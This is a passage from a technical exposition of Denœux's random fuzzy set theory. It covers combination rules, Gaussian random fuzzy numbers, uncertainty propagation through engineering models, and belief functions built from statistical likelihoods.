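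A probability distribution shows the difference between soft and hard normalisation more clearly. Suppose each of four parcel sizes has probability 0.25, and a trustworthy source then tells us that the parcel is "mid-sized". Combining "mid-sized" with a single size gives that size, with a height equal to its degree of membership in "mid-sized". Soft normalisation therefore multiplies each probability by this degree and rescales, giving 0.192, 0.385, 0.308 and 0.115. Hard normalisation ignores the heights and leaves all four probabilities at 0.25, so the new information has no effect. This is a strong reason to prefer soft normalisation, which extends Bayesian conditioning to fuzzy events.

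Soft normalisation also preserves the multiplication of contour functions. With fuzzy focal sets, the plausibility of a single answer θ is its average membership degree, so pl₁(θ) is the sum of pᵢ F̃ᵢ(θ) and pl₂(θ) is the sum of qⱼ G̃ⱼ(θ). After combination,

pl₁₂(θ) = the sum of [pᵢ qⱼ hᵢⱼ / (1 − κ)] × [F̃ᵢ(θ) G̃ⱼ(θ) / hᵢⱼ] over all pairs with hᵢⱼ > 0

The heights cancel. Pairs with height 0 contribute nothing because their product is 0 everywhere, so we can include them and split the double sum into two factors:

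pl₁₂(θ) = [the sum of pᵢ F̃ᵢ(θ)] × [the sum of qⱼ G̃ⱼ(θ)] / (1 − κ) = pl₁(θ) pl₂(θ) / (1 − κ)

Under hard normalisation, the heights stay in the denominator and the sum does not split.

Associativity follows from a similar cancellation. If we combine F̃ with G̃ and then combine the result with H̃, the heights from the two steps multiply to the height of F̃G̃H̃, whichever two we combine first. Denœux adds that the rule allows us to eliminate variables one at a time, so the fusion algorithm for problems with many variables still works.

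The R package evreg implements the rule for Gaussian random fuzzy numbers, with soft normalisation by default and hard normalisation as an option. According to R Documentation's *Combination of Gaussian random fuzzy numbers*, the function returns a degree of conflict of 0 under hard normalisation. Bell curves never reach 0, so no two contradict each other completely, however far apart their centres are.

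### The same curves, read in two ways

Denœux uses two bell-shaped membership functions to show how much the combined result depends on the kind of evidence. A Gaussian fuzzy number with centre m and precision h has the membership function exp(−h(x − m)²/2), so a higher precision means a narrower curve. The first curve has centre 0 and precision 0.3, and the second has centre 1 and precision 0.5.

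If the curves represent two vague but fully reliable reports, we multiply them and rescale. The product of two such curves is a curve of the same form, apart from a constant factor. The precisions sum to 0.8, and the new centre is the average of the old centres weighted by precision, (0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)/0.8 = 0.625.

The same curves can also represent evidence that is precise but not fully reliable. Each curve then defines a random interval, which is its α-cut at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To combine two curves, we draw their levels independently, intersect the resulting intervals and discard the draws in which the intervals do not overlap. Denœux calculates the result by simulation, while the figures in the right-hand column below come from numerical integration.

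| | Vague, reliable evidence | Precise, partly reliable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of conflict | 0.089 | 0.006 |
| Plausibility of the value 0.625 | 1 | 0.916 |
| Belief in "X ≤ 0.625" | 0 | 0.05 |
| Plausibility of "X ≤ 0.625" | 1 | 0.97 |
| Belief in "X is between −1 and 2" | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The two contour functions have the same shape, since both are proportional to the product of the original curves, but the belief functions differ. Neither reading is always more cautious. The first gives more belief to the interval from −1 to 2, and the second gives more to "X ≤ 0.625".

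The difference between the two readings depends on how far the sources disagree. If the two curves have the same centre, all their α-cuts are nested and both readings give the same answer. If the centres are 0 and 6 and both curves have precision 1, the first reading gives a curve centred on 3 with precision 2. The value 3 then has plausibility 1, although its degree in each report was only 0.011. Under the second reading, its plausibility is about 0.19.

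This is a milder form of the problem with Zadeh's two doctors, and the generalised rule does not remove it. Denœux repeats earlier authors' warning about rescaling when the height is close to 0, because dividing by a small number makes the result very sensitive to the exact shapes of the curves. If we can assume only that at least one source is reliable, he suggests taking a union instead. If the sources give an answer membership degrees u and v, its degree in the union is u + v − uv. In this example the union has one peak near 0 and another near 6, which better describes two sources that disagree.

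### Is the evidence vague or unreliable?

In ordinary Dempster–Shafer theory, a belief function contains everything we need to combine it with independent evidence. With random fuzzy sets, we also have to decide whether the evidence is vague or unreliable.

Denœux accepts this consequence. He points out that users already have to examine the evidence behind two belief functions to judge whether it is independent, and he asks them to judge its fuzziness as well. By his criterion, users should apply a rule from possibility theory when the evidence is fully reliable but vague, and Dempster's rule when it is precise but uncertain and points to nested sets.

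The criterion is clear in simple cases, and the definition of a random fuzzy set suggests how to apply it. We can ask whether learning some fact would replace the graded curve with a definite set. If a witness may have been drunk, learning whether he was sober would do this. No fact would do it for "close to 1.5", because the phrase would still be vague even if the colleague told us everything about how she made the report.

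Other cases are harder to classify. Couso treats the nested circles of a GPS specification as a fuzzy set, but each circle has a sharp edge and a stated error rate, which by Denœux's criterion looks like precise, uncertain evidence. Combining readings from two receivers that disagree would give different results under the two descriptions. An engineer who draws a curve around a best guess may not know whether its slope represents doubt or vagueness, and may never have had to distinguish them.

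Statistical data do not fit the criterion well either. A likelihood function contains no vague words, yet Denœux treats it as fuzzy evidence, which he calls surprising. His reason is that two independent samples should give the same result whether we analyse them separately and combine the results or pool them first. The argument is sound, but it relies on knowing in advance what the combined result should be, and we rarely know that for expert opinions.

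Choosing the wrong reading does limited damage. The two readings give proportional contour functions, so they rank single answers the same way and give the same ratios between their plausibilities. They also give the same final result if any source in the combination is an ordinary probability distribution, because the result then depends on the other sources only through their contour functions. The choice therefore matters only when there is no prior distribution, which is also when belief functions have the most to offer.

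### Dependent and partly reliable sources

Like Dempster's rule, the generalised rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and it overcounts any evidence they share. If we combine a Gaussian fuzzy number with itself, its precision doubles although we have learned nothing new. Taking the minimum avoids this for plain fuzzy sets, but the operation is no longer associative when we rescale the result.

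Gaussian random fuzzy numbers, whose centres are normal random variables, let us represent degrees of dependence. A conference paper, *Combination of Dependent Gaussian Random Fuzzy Numbers*, gives formulas for combining any number of them when a correlation matrix describes their dependence. For example, two forecasting models trained on overlapping data could have a correlation of 0.5, which places them between independent sources and copies. If the centres are fixed, however, as in the example with centres 0 and 1, their correlation is undefined and we still have to choose between the product and the minimum.

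*Combination of dependent and partially reliable Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* (Denœux, 2024) extends these formulas to dependent sources by adding an operation that minimises the conflict between them, and to partially reliable sources by introducing two forms of discounting, which Denœux calls possibilistic and evidential. It then defines several combination rules, each with a correlation matrix and a list of discounting coefficients as parameters.

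These parameters could be as hard to judge as the difference between vague and unreliable evidence, but they can be estimated if there is enough data. Denœux combines the predictions of machine-learning models that use different sets of inputs, and finds that optimising the parameters can improve performance. In the example of two colleagues and one parcel, there are no past cases to learn from, so the correlation and the discounting coefficients still have to be judged.

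## Gaussian random fuzzy numbers and their use in numerical models

Triangular random fuzzy numbers are awkward to combine because the product of two triangular membership functions is not triangular, and each further piece of evidence makes the resulting function more complicated. Combining two Gaussian random fuzzy numbers avoids this problem because the result is another Gaussian random fuzzy number.

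### Mean, variance and precision

A Gaussian random fuzzy number starts from a normal random variable M with mean μ and variance σ². For each value of M, the focal set is the bell curve with centre M and precision h, whose membership function is exp(−h(x − M)²/2). The notation is X̃ ~ Ñ(μ, σ², h).

Suppose a technician says that an oven was "around" the temperature on its display, and the display's error is normally distributed. σ describes the display's error, and h describes how loosely she used the word "around". 1/√h is easier to judge than h because it has the same units as X. A value 1/√h from the centre has membership 0.61, and a value twice as far away has membership 0.14.

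The older representations appear when the parameters take extreme values:

| Parameters | What the model becomes |
| --- | --- |
| h infinite | a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ² |
| σ² = 0 | a possibility distribution: one bell curve centred on μ |
| h infinite and σ² = 0 | the known number μ |
| h = 0 | total ignorance, for any μ and σ² |

Ignorance is therefore different from a very large variance. If σ² grows while h stays positive, the plausibility of every bounded interval shrinks towards 0, whereas if h = 0, every non-empty set has plausibility 1. In *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities*, Xing, Mo and colleagues (2026) predict cancer survival from tissue images and gene activity. When a patient lacks one of the two, they set its precision h to 0, so it has no effect on the combined prediction.

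### Belief and plausibility of an interval

The contour function is the average membership of x over all positions of the centre:

pl(x) = exp(−h(x − μ)² / (2(1 + hσ²))) / √(1 + hσ²)

This is another bell curve, lower and wider than the focal sets. Its precision is 1/(σ² + 1/h), so both sources of uncertainty widen it. Its height, 1/√(1 + hσ²), falls as the centre becomes more variable relative to the width of the focal sets.

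The α-cut of a focal set runs from M − √(−2 ln α / h) to M + √(−2 ln α / h). The average of this half-width over all levels α is √(π/(2h)), so the lower and upper expectations are

μ − √(π/(2h)) and μ + √(π/(2h)).

As with the triangles, the gap between the lower and upper expectations depends only on the imprecision of the focal sets, not on σ. For h = 1, the two expectations lie about 1.25 on either side of μ.

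To find the plausibility of an interval [x, y], we consider where the centre M falls. If M lies inside the interval, the interval has possibility 1. If M lies below x, the best value in the interval is x, with membership exp(−h(x − M)²/2). If M lies above y, the best value is y. We then average over M. The calculation relies on one fact about bell curves: multiplying exp(−h(x − M)²/2) by the normal density of M gives pl(x) times another normal density, with mean (μ + hσ²x)/(1 + hσ²) and variance σ²/(1 + hσ²). Writing s = σ√(1 + hσ²), we get

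Pl([x, y]) = Φ((y − μ)/σ) − Φ((x − μ)/σ) + pl(x) Φ((x − μ)/s) + pl(y) [1 − Φ((y − μ)/s)]

For belief, we need the average necessity, which is 1 minus the highest membership outside the interval. If M lies outside the interval, the necessity is 0. If M lies inside, the highest membership outside belongs to the nearer endpoint. We therefore split the interval at its midpoint c = (x + y)/2. When M lies between x and c, the necessity is 1 − exp(−h(x − M)²/2), and when M lies between c and y, it is 1 − exp(−h(y − M)²/2). Integrating each half with the same fact about bell curves gives

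Bel([x, y]) = Φ((y − μ)/σ) − Φ((x − μ)/σ) − pl(x) [Φ((c − μ + (y − x)hσ²/2)/s) − Φ((x − μ)/s)] − pl(y) [Φ((y − μ)/s) − Φ((c − μ − (y − x)hσ²/2)/s)]

This agrees with the formula that Xing and colleagues use. The versions in Denœux's 2022 preprint and in *An Evidential Neural Network Model for Regression Based on Random Fuzzy Numbers* omit the two terms in (y − x)hσ²/2 and are wrong. For Ñ(0, 1, 1) and the interval from −2 to 2, they give a belief of 0.735 instead of the correct 0.516. The belief is the average necessity, which cannot exceed 0.715. This is because the necessity is at most 0.865 when M lies within 1 of the mean (probability 0.683) and at most 0.393 otherwise.

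The same interval shows what happens when we combine both kinds of uncertainty:

| Model | Belief in [−2, 2] | Plausibility of [−2, 2] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal variable, σ² = 1 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Fixed bell curve, h = 1 | 0.865 | 1 |
| Ñ(0, 1, 1) | 0.516 | 0.995 |

The belief is well below the other two values because the centre is often close to an endpoint, and a bell curve of this width then extends past it.

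For one-sided events the formulas are shorter:

Bel(X ≤ y) = Φ((y − μ)/σ) − pl(y) Φ((y − μ)/s)

Pl(X ≤ y) = Φ((y − μ)/σ) + pl(y) [1 − Φ((y − μ)/s)]

The contour function pl(y) is exactly the difference between the upper and lower bounds that the evidence places on the probability that the quantity falls below y.

### Combining two Gaussian random fuzzy numbers

Suppose Ñ(μ₁, σ₁², h₁) and Ñ(μ₂, σ₂², h₂) represent independent evidence, with centres M₁ and M₂. As with two fixed bell curves, their product has precision h₁ + h₂ and centre (h₁M₁ + h₂M₂)/(h₁ + h₂). Its height is exp(−h̄(M₁ − M₂)²/2), where h̄ = h₁h₂/(h₁ + h₂).

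The generalised rule weights each pair of centres by this height, which favours pairs that lie close together. The weighted centres still follow a joint normal distribution, but they are now correlated, and their means have moved towards each other. With D = 1 + h̄(σ₁² + σ₂²), the new parameters are

mean of M₁: [μ₁(1 + h̄σ₂²) + μ₂h̄σ₁²] / D

mean of M₂: [μ₂(1 + h̄σ₁²) + μ₁h̄σ₂²] / D

variance of M₁: σ₁²(1 + h̄σ₂²) / D

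variance of M₂: σ₂²(1 + h̄σ₁²) / D

covariance: h̄σ₁²σ₂² / D

The combined centre is a weighted average of M₁ and M₂, so it is normal too. The result is again a Gaussian random fuzzy number, with precision h₁ + h₂. The degree of conflict κ is 1 minus the average height, which works out as

1 − κ = exp(−h̄(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2D)) / √D

For Ñ(0, 1, 1) and Ñ(2, 1, 1), h̄ = 0.5 and D = 2. The weighting moves the means of the centres from 0 and 2 to 0.5 and 1.5, reduces each variance from 1 to 0.75, and gives the centres a covariance of 0.25. The combined centre is their plain average, with mean 1 and variance (0.75 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.25)/4 = 0.5, so the result is Ñ(1, 0.5, 2). Since 1 − κ = e^(−0.5)/√2 ≈ 0.429, the conflict κ is about 0.57.

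We can check this with the contour functions, whose product should equal (1 − κ) times the combined contour function. At x = 1, both original contour functions equal e^(−0.25)/√2 = 0.551, and their product is 0.303. The combined contour function at x = 1 is 1/√(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.707, and multiplying it by 1 − κ = 0.429 gives 0.303. At x = 0, the product of the original contour functions is 0.707 × 0.260 = 0.184. The combined contour function there is 0.429, and multiplying it by 1 − κ gives 0.429 × 0.429 = 0.184.

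A conflict of 0.57 between these sources is less alarming than it would be between two fixed bell curves. Even if both means had been 0, the conflict would have been 0.29, because the two centres vary independently and rarely coincide.

The contour functions also lead to a shorter way of combining. Let v = σ² + 1/h for each source, the inverse precision of its contour function. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions, so

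1/v₁₂ = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

μ₁₂ = v₁₂ (μ₁/v₁ + μ₂/v₂)

h₁₂ = h₁ + h₂

σ₁₂² = v₁₂ − 1/h₁₂

In the example, v₁ = v₂ = 2, so v₁₂ = 1 and σ₁₂² = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

If one source is a normal variable, its precision is infinite, and so is the combined precision. Combining N(0, 1) with Ñ(2, 1, 1) gives a normal variable with mean 0.67 and variance 0.67, the same result as Bayes' rule with the second source's contour function as the likelihood. Two normal variables combine in the usual precision-weighted way, but only as a limiting case, because two exact values drawn independently coincide with probability 0 and the degree of conflict tends to 1.

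Hard normalisation ignores the heights and has simpler formulas, because it keeps the original variances and averages the centres. It gives the same result as soft normalisation for two sources with equal variance and precision, but otherwise the results can differ noticeably. For example, when the sources are Ñ(0, 1, 1) and Ñ(2, 0, 1), so that the second centre is fixed at 2, soft normalisation gives a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.17, while hard normalisation gives 1 and 0.25. The means differ because only soft normalisation shifts the variable centre towards the fixed one when the two disagree.

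### Several quantities and other shapes

The vector version describes several quantities at once. The mean becomes a vector μ, the variance a covariance matrix Σ, and the precision a matrix H. Each focal set has the membership function exp(−½(x − M)ᵀH(x − M)), and its α-cuts are ellipsoids.

The two matrices express different kinds of dependence. If the wind and snow loads on a roof tend to peak together, that is a fact about the process and belongs in the off-diagonal entries of Σ. If someone measured two beams with the same badly marked ruler, the ruler's error affects both lengths, and this belongs in the off-diagonal entries of H. If both matrices are diagonal, the vector is the combination of separate pieces of evidence about each quantity, and Denœux calls it non-interactive.

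The combination formulas carry over with V = Σ + H⁻¹ in place of v. To drop some of the quantities, we keep the blocks of μ, Σ and H⁻¹ for the others. The evidence provides no information in directions where H is zero, so we can extend evidence about one quantity to a larger set without adding information about the rest.

Dempster had earlier proposed another extension of the multivariate normal distribution, which he called normal belief functions. Their focal sets are parallel lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat spaces, with a normal distribution over their positions. They suit problems built on linear equations, such as linear regression or the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object. Normal belief functions cannot represent vague evidence, and Gaussian random fuzzy vectors cannot represent exact linear equations. Denœux left it to future research to develop a model that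 can represent both.

Bell curves are a poor fit for quantities such as lifetimes, which cannot be negative. *An evidential time-to-event prediction model based on Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* (2024) therefore uses lognormal random fuzzy numbers as well as Gaussian ones. A lognormal random fuzzy number describes a lifetime T by modelling ln T with a Gaussian random fuzzy number Y. The belief that T ≤ t is then the belief that Y ≤ ln t, and the contour function of T at t is the contour function of Y at ln t, without the correction factor of 1/t that a probability density would need.

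Taking logarithms is a one-to-one change of variable, so it also leaves the heights of products unchanged. We can therefore combine the evidence before or after the change and get the same result and the same degree of conflict. Other one-to-one functions, such as the log-odds for a proportion between 0 and 1, give further families in the same way. The triangular numbers described earlier have bounded focal sets, which may suit a tolerance with hard limits, but the combination rule does not preserve their triangular form.

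### Passing uncertain inputs through a model

Engineers often trust a formula or simulation Y = g(X) but are unsure of its inputs, some of which vary at random while others are fixed but poorly known. They can represent the inputs as plain sets and compute the set of possible outputs, but Denœux points out that this set can be too wide to be useful, or too narrow if the input sets leave out some of the uncertainty.

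Hybrid methods that treat some inputs as random and others as imprecise go back at least two decades. Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, compared four approaches using an example in risk assessment. *Joint Treatment of Imprecision and Randomness in Uncertainty Propagation* describes a method for physical models in which some parameters have probability distributions and others have possibility distributions or belief functions. A random fuzzy set can represent a single input that is both variable and imprecise.

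The principle is to pass each focal set through the model. For a centre m, the membership of an output y is the highest membership of any input that produces it:

Ỹ(m)(y) = the highest value of X̃(m)(x) over all x with g(x) = y

Belief and plausibility then come from averaging over the random centres as usual.

If g is affine, g(x) = a + Ax, the output is again a Gaussian random fuzzy vector:

Ỹ ~ Ñ(a + Aμ, AΣAᵀ, (AH⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹)

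Summing two non-interactive inputs adds their means, variances and inverse precisions. If both inputs have precision h = 1, their sum has h = 1/2, and the width 1/√h grows from 1 to 1.41.

Denœux's 2022 paper also gives a different rule for sums, under which the widths themselves add, so the sum has a width of 2 and a precision of only 1/4. The two rules differ in how they calculate the joint membership of the inputs. The lecture multiplies the separate memberships, whereas the 2022 rule takes the smaller one. With the minimum, a joint deviation is as possible as the less possible of the two deviations alone, as in a worst-case tolerance calculation. With the product, a joint deviation is less possible than either deviation alone, so imprecision partly cancels as random errors do. For a sum of 100 equally imprecise inputs, the width grows by a factor of 10 under the product and 100 under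 the minimum. As when combining reports, the product suits unrelated sources of evidence. If one expert with a consistent bias supplied all the inputs, the product would understate the imprecision.

### Four approximations for nonlinear models

When g is nonlinear, the image of a bell curve is usually not a bell curve. In his July 2026 lecture, Denœux compares four ways to approximate the image.

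- Global linearisation replaces g by its tangent at the mean input and applies the affine result. For a single output, this gives the mean g(μ), the variance ∇gᵀΣ∇g and the precision 1/(∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g), where ∇g is the gradient of g at μ. It needs almost no computation.
- Local linearisation draws many centres m and uses a separate tangent at each one. The output focal set for m is a bell curve with centre g(m) and precision 1/(∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g), with the gradient now taken at m.
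- The direct method draws centres and sets up a grid of output values. For each centre m and each output value y, it searches for the input with g(x) = y that minimises (x − m)ᵀH(x − m). With 1,000 centres and 100 grid values, this means 100,000 constrained optimisations.
- The sample-based method runs the model once on a large cloud of input points and sorts the outputs into bins. For each centre m, the membership of a bin is the highest membership, under the focal set for m, of any input that landed in it. All the centres share the same model runs.

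The function Y = X² shows how far linearisation can go wrong. Let X̃ ~ Ñ(0, 1, 1) and consider the event Y ≥ 4. This event occurs when X lies outside the interval from −2 to 2, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.516 = 0.484. The tangent to x² at 0 is flat, so global linearisation gives an output of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, and the event has a plausibility of 0. Local linearisation gives 0.26, which is closer because most of the sampled centres are away from 0. It is still too low because, for centres inside the interval, the tangent rises more slowly than the curve and underestimates how easily the output can reach 4.

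The sample-based method avoids tangents, but the number of points it needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten points per input, a model with three inputs needs 1,000 runs, and a model with ten inputs needs ten billion.

### The short column

Denœux tests the four methods on a standard problem in structural reliability. A short column with a rectangular cross-section of width w and depth d carries an axial force F and a bending moment Q, and its material has yield stress S. The column is safe if

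g = 1 − 4Q/(wd²S) − F²/(w²d²S²)

is at least 0. In a purely probabilistic analysis from 1997, Kuschel and Rackwitz took F to be normal with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and Q to be normal with mean 2,000 and standard deviation 400. S was lognormal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. They looked for the smallest cross-section, with w between 5 and 15 and d between 15 and 25, that kept the probability of failure at or below 0.00621. The answer was w = 8.668 and d = 25. Since the width could have been smaller, only the probability limit stops it from shrinking, and the design uses its full allowance of 0.00621.

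Denœux keeps this design and adds imprecision. The inputs are F, Q and ln S, with a correlation of 0.5 between F and Q. For each input, he sets 1/√h to 5% or 10% of its mean. The table shows the plausibility of failure and the run time in seconds for each of the four methods.

| Method | Plausibility, 5% | Time, 5% | Plausibility, 10% | Time, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global linearisation | 0.00375 | about 0 | 0.0278 | about 0 |
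| Local linearisation | 0.0289 | 0.023 | 0.0898 | 0.022 |
| Direct | 0.0404 | 45.7 | 0.156 | 50.5 |
| Sample-based | 0.0387 | 1.07 | 0.157 | 1.17 |

The direct method gives a plausibility of failure about 6.5 times the probabilistic limit at 5% imprecision and about 25 times the limit at 10%. The sample-based method comes within about 4% of these values in roughly a fortieth of the time. Local linearisation gives values that are 28% and 42% too low, respectively.

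At 5%, global linearisation gives a plausibility of failure below 0.00621, the probability of failure without imprecision. The true value cannot be that low, because imprecision can only raise the plausibility above that probability. An engineer who relied on this method would conclude that the design still met its limit by a wide margin.

At the mean inputs, g is 0.488. The linearised output has a variance of 0.0213, and at 5% imprecision its precision is about 245. The one-sided formula for Pl(Y ≤ 0) then gives 0.00375, as in the table. Without imprecision, the linearised model gives a failure probability of 0.0004, about a fifteenth of 0.00621. Most of the error therefore comes from the curvature of g in the region where the column fails, far from the mean inputs. Linearising g would cause the same problem in an ordinary probabilistic analysis.

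In the linearised model, the random fuzzy approach keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate and gives failure a belief of 0.00008 and a plausibility of 0.00375. Someone who preferred a single probability distribution could add 1/h to the variance, raising it from 0.0213 to 0.0254, and would get a failure probability of 0.0011. This probability lies between the belief and the plausibility, but a reader cannot tell from it how much depends on treating ignorance as chance.

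The imprecision levels deserve more scrutiny than the lecture gives them. For the yield stress, 5% means 5% of the mean of ln S, which depends on the unit of stress. With a mean stress of 5, this corresponds to a change of about 8% in the stress itself. In units a thousand times smaller, it would correspond to a change of about 53%. This choice strongly affects the result, because the yield stress accounts for about 83% of the output's imprecision at the 5% level in the linearised model. Setting 1/√h for ln S directly, from a judgement such as "the typical strength could be off by 5%", would avoid the problem.

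Denœux suggests starting with either kind of linearisation and, where feasible, checking important risk estimates with the direct or sample-based method. The column example supports the checking more strongly than it supports starting with linearisation. It is also an easy case, with three inputs and a formula that takes almost no time to evaluate. For a simulation that takes an hour per run, both the direct and sample-based methods would need a faster substitute for the model.

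He also proposes a robust version of the design problem, which minimises the cross-section while keeping the plausibility of failure below some level η. The old limit of 0.00621 is not an obvious choice for η, because it is a stricter requirement when applied to plausibility. How much stricter depends on how imprecise the inputs are.

### Fuzzy mass functions in differential equations

Chavarri, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of various types of uncertainty in biological computational models*, instead assign each kind of uncertainty to separate inputs. They represent vague inputs by fuzzy sets, inputs with incomplete evidence by ordinary mass functions on intervals, and variable inputs by probability distributions. The fuzzy sets and intervals together form a finite number of fuzzy focal sets, each with its own mass. This method does not require Gaussian inputs, but it cannot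 represent a single input as both variable and imprecise.

For each focal set, the method takes several α-cuts and searches each one for the smallest and largest output, which are the ends of the corresponding α-cut of the output. It uses the minimum for joint memberships, so the α-cut for several fuzzy inputs is a box, and the method amounts to a worst-case interval calculation at each level.

The first example is the equation u″ − 10u′ − ξ₁u = 4t, with u(0) = ζ and u′(0) = ξ₂. The coefficient ξ₁ is a triangular fuzzy number whose membership peaks at 9 and falls to 0 at 4 and 14. Membership for the starting slope ξ₂ peaks at 2 and falls to 0 at 0 and 3. The starting value ζ has masses of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the intervals [0.5, 0.8], [0.8, 1.1] and [1.1, 1.4]. At t = 0.25, the output has three fuzzy focal sets with the same three masses. The set with mass 0.7 has full membership between 3.91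 and 4.46. Computing this set took eleven α-levels and a grid of 45,000 input points.

When some inputs are random, the method first averages the output over them, holding the imprecise inputs fixed. To keep the computation manageable, it replaces the model with a polynomial in the random inputs, a technique called generalised polynomial chaos. It then propagates the imprecise inputs through the averaged model as before. In the second example, u″ = yu with y uniform between 2 and 5, a polynomial of degree 4 gave almost exact results.

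Chavarri and colleagues also prove an error bound. They define a distance between two fuzzy mass functions by comparing matching focal sets cut by cut and averaging over the levels and masses. If the polynomial's average error over the random inputs is at most ε for every value of the imprecise inputs, then the computed output lies within ε of the correct one. In the second example, both errors fell roughly exponentially as the degree of the polynomial rose. The bound does not cover the search for the smallest and largest outputs, which a coarse grid can miss. The lecture on the short column gives no such bound and instead compares its approximations with the direct method.

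The more important difference is that Chavarri and colleagues average over the random inputs before they handle the imprecise ones, so their belief and plausibility concern the expected output. They apply the method to a model of a heart cell stimulated every 600 milliseconds, to estimate how long each electrical pulse lasts. One time constant of the model is fuzzy, one has a mass function on three intervals, and two are normally distributed. The method gives a fuzzy mass function for the pulse duration averaged over the normally distributed inputs. To judge how plausible it is that a particular cell's pulse lasts dangerously long, a doctor also needs the spread around that average. Denœux's focal-set approach keeps the spread, because each random centre gives its own output focal set.

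## Learning about a parameter from data

Statistical data are another kind of evidence. Suppose a process succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and 7 of 10 independent trials succeed. A Bayesian would start from a prior distribution on θ and update it, but choosing a prior when we know nothing about θ brings back the problems of the principle of indifference. Allowing every possible prior doesn't help, because data can't change a prior concentrated on one value. However many trials we ran, the posterior probability that θ is at most 0.5 could still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior. The methods below instead build a belief function on θ from the data and the statistical model alone.

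### The likelihood as a contour function

The likelihood L(θ) is the probability that the model gives to the observed data if θ is the true value. Here it is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is largest at θ = 0.7. In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed dividing the likelihood by its maximum and using the result as the contour function of a consonant belief function:

pl(θ) = L(θ) / max L = (θ/0.7)⁷ ((1 − θ)/0.3)³

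The plausibility of a set is then the highest value pl takes on that set. Among values of θ up to 0.5, pl is highest at 0.5, where it equals 0.439. So "θ is at most 0.5" has plausibility 0.44 and belief 0, and "θ is above 0.5" has plausibility 1 and belief 0.56.

In 2014, Denœux gave three requirements that together lead to this belief function:

1. It depends on the data only through the likelihood.
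2. If a prior distribution is available, combining the two by Dempster's rule gives the Bayesian posterior.
3. Among all belief functions that meet the first two requirements, it is the least committed, meaning the least informative.

Dempster's rule multiplies the prior by the contour function, so the contour function must be a constant times the likelihood to meet the second requirement. Plausibility cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible constant is 1/max L. Denœux compares information using the commonality Q(A), the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. Q(A) is larger for less committed belief functions, but it cannot exceed the lowest plausibility of any single answer in A. Nested focal sets reach this limit for every A.

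### Why Shafer gave the method up

Suppose the ten trials came from two independent samples, with 4 successes out of 5 in the first and 3 out of 5 in the second. The plausibility that θ is at most 0.5 is 0.381 from the first sample and 0.904 from the second. If we treat these results as ordinary consonant belief functions and combine them by Dempster's rule, the plausibility is 0.356, but if we analyse the ten trials together, it is 0.439. The result therefore depends on whether we combine the samples before or after analysing them, and Shafer abandoned the method for this reason.

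This problem is hard to fix within ordinary belief functions. Suppose we require independent samples to combine by Dempster's rule, keep the first two requirements above and add some regularity conditions. The only solution is then a probability distribution proportional to the likelihood, which is the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior. Halpern and Fagin used this result to question whether belief functions are useful for statistical evidence.

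Denœux solves this problem by treating the relative likelihood as a fuzzy set of "likely values" of θ instead of a random set with sharp boundaries. The belief function for each sample stays the same, but the generalised product-intersection rule now multiplies the two relative likelihoods and rescales the product, which gives the same result as pooling the samples. In the example, the product at 0.5 is 0.381 × 0.904 = 0.345 and its height (maximum over θ) is 0.785, so the combined relative likelihood at 0.5 is 0.345 / 0.785 = 0.439. Infinitely many random fuzzy sets produce the same belief function as the relative likelihood, but in general only the one with a single fuzzy focal set combines correctly across samples.

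The representation doesn't require a prior, but if we have one, the result still agrees with Bayes' rule. For example, combining the fuzzy set with a uniform prior on θ gives the usual posterior, in which the probability that θ is at most 0.5 is 0.113.

### Predicting a new observation

We often care more about the next observation than about the parameter. Let y₁, …, yₙ be independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ, and let ȳ be their average. The relative likelihood is

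exp(−n(θ − ȳ)²/(2σ²)),

a Gaussian fuzzy number with centre ȳ and precision n/σ².

Denœux (2026), in *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets*, writes a future observation as a function of the parameter and a noise variable with a known distribution. Here that function is Y = θ + σU, where U is standard normal. Suppose first that we knew the noise value u. Then Y could equal y only if θ = y − σu, so the possibility of y is the relative likelihood of that θ:

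exp(−n(y − ȳ − σu)²/(2σ²))

This is a bell curve with centre ȳ + σu and precision n/σ². Since U is random, the centre is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ². The prediction is therefore a Gaussian random fuzzy number:

Ỹ ~ Ñ(ȳ, σ², n/σ²)

More data cannot reduce the noise variance σ², but they increase n/σ², the precision of our knowledge of θ. For the event "Y is at most ȳ", the one-sided formulas give a belief of ½(1 − 1/√(n + 1)) and a plausibility of ½(1 + 1/√(n + 1)). With 10 observations these are 0.35 and 0.65, and with 100 they are 0.45 and 0.55.

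The contour function of the prediction has inverse precision σ² + σ²/n, which is also the variance of the standard Bayesian prediction from a flat prior. The Bayesian prediction gives "Y is at most ȳ" a probability of 0.5 for any n, whereas the random fuzzy number shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. For other models, including neural networks, Denœux approximates the logarithm of the relative likelihood by a quadratic function and the prediction equation by a linear one, which again gives a Gaussian random fuzzy number.

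### Objections to the three requirements

Serafín Moral criticised the axiomatic basis of the likelihood method in 2014. According to Cuzzolin, a major objection to the method is that it does not commute with combination or conditioning, so the result can depend on whether we perform these operations before or after turning the data into a belief function.

The two samples above show the problem for combination, and the fuzzy reading removes it. For conditioning, whether the order matters depends on the rule. Suppose we learn that θ is at most 0.5. Dempster conditioning divides the contour function by its maximum over the remaining values, which gives the same result as restricting the model from the start. Under credal conditioning, the order matters because "θ is at most 0.5" had belief 0. Conditioning on it therefore leaves bounds of 0 and 1 on every statement that is true for some of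 the remaining values and false for others, although the ten trials clearly favour 0.5 over 0.1.

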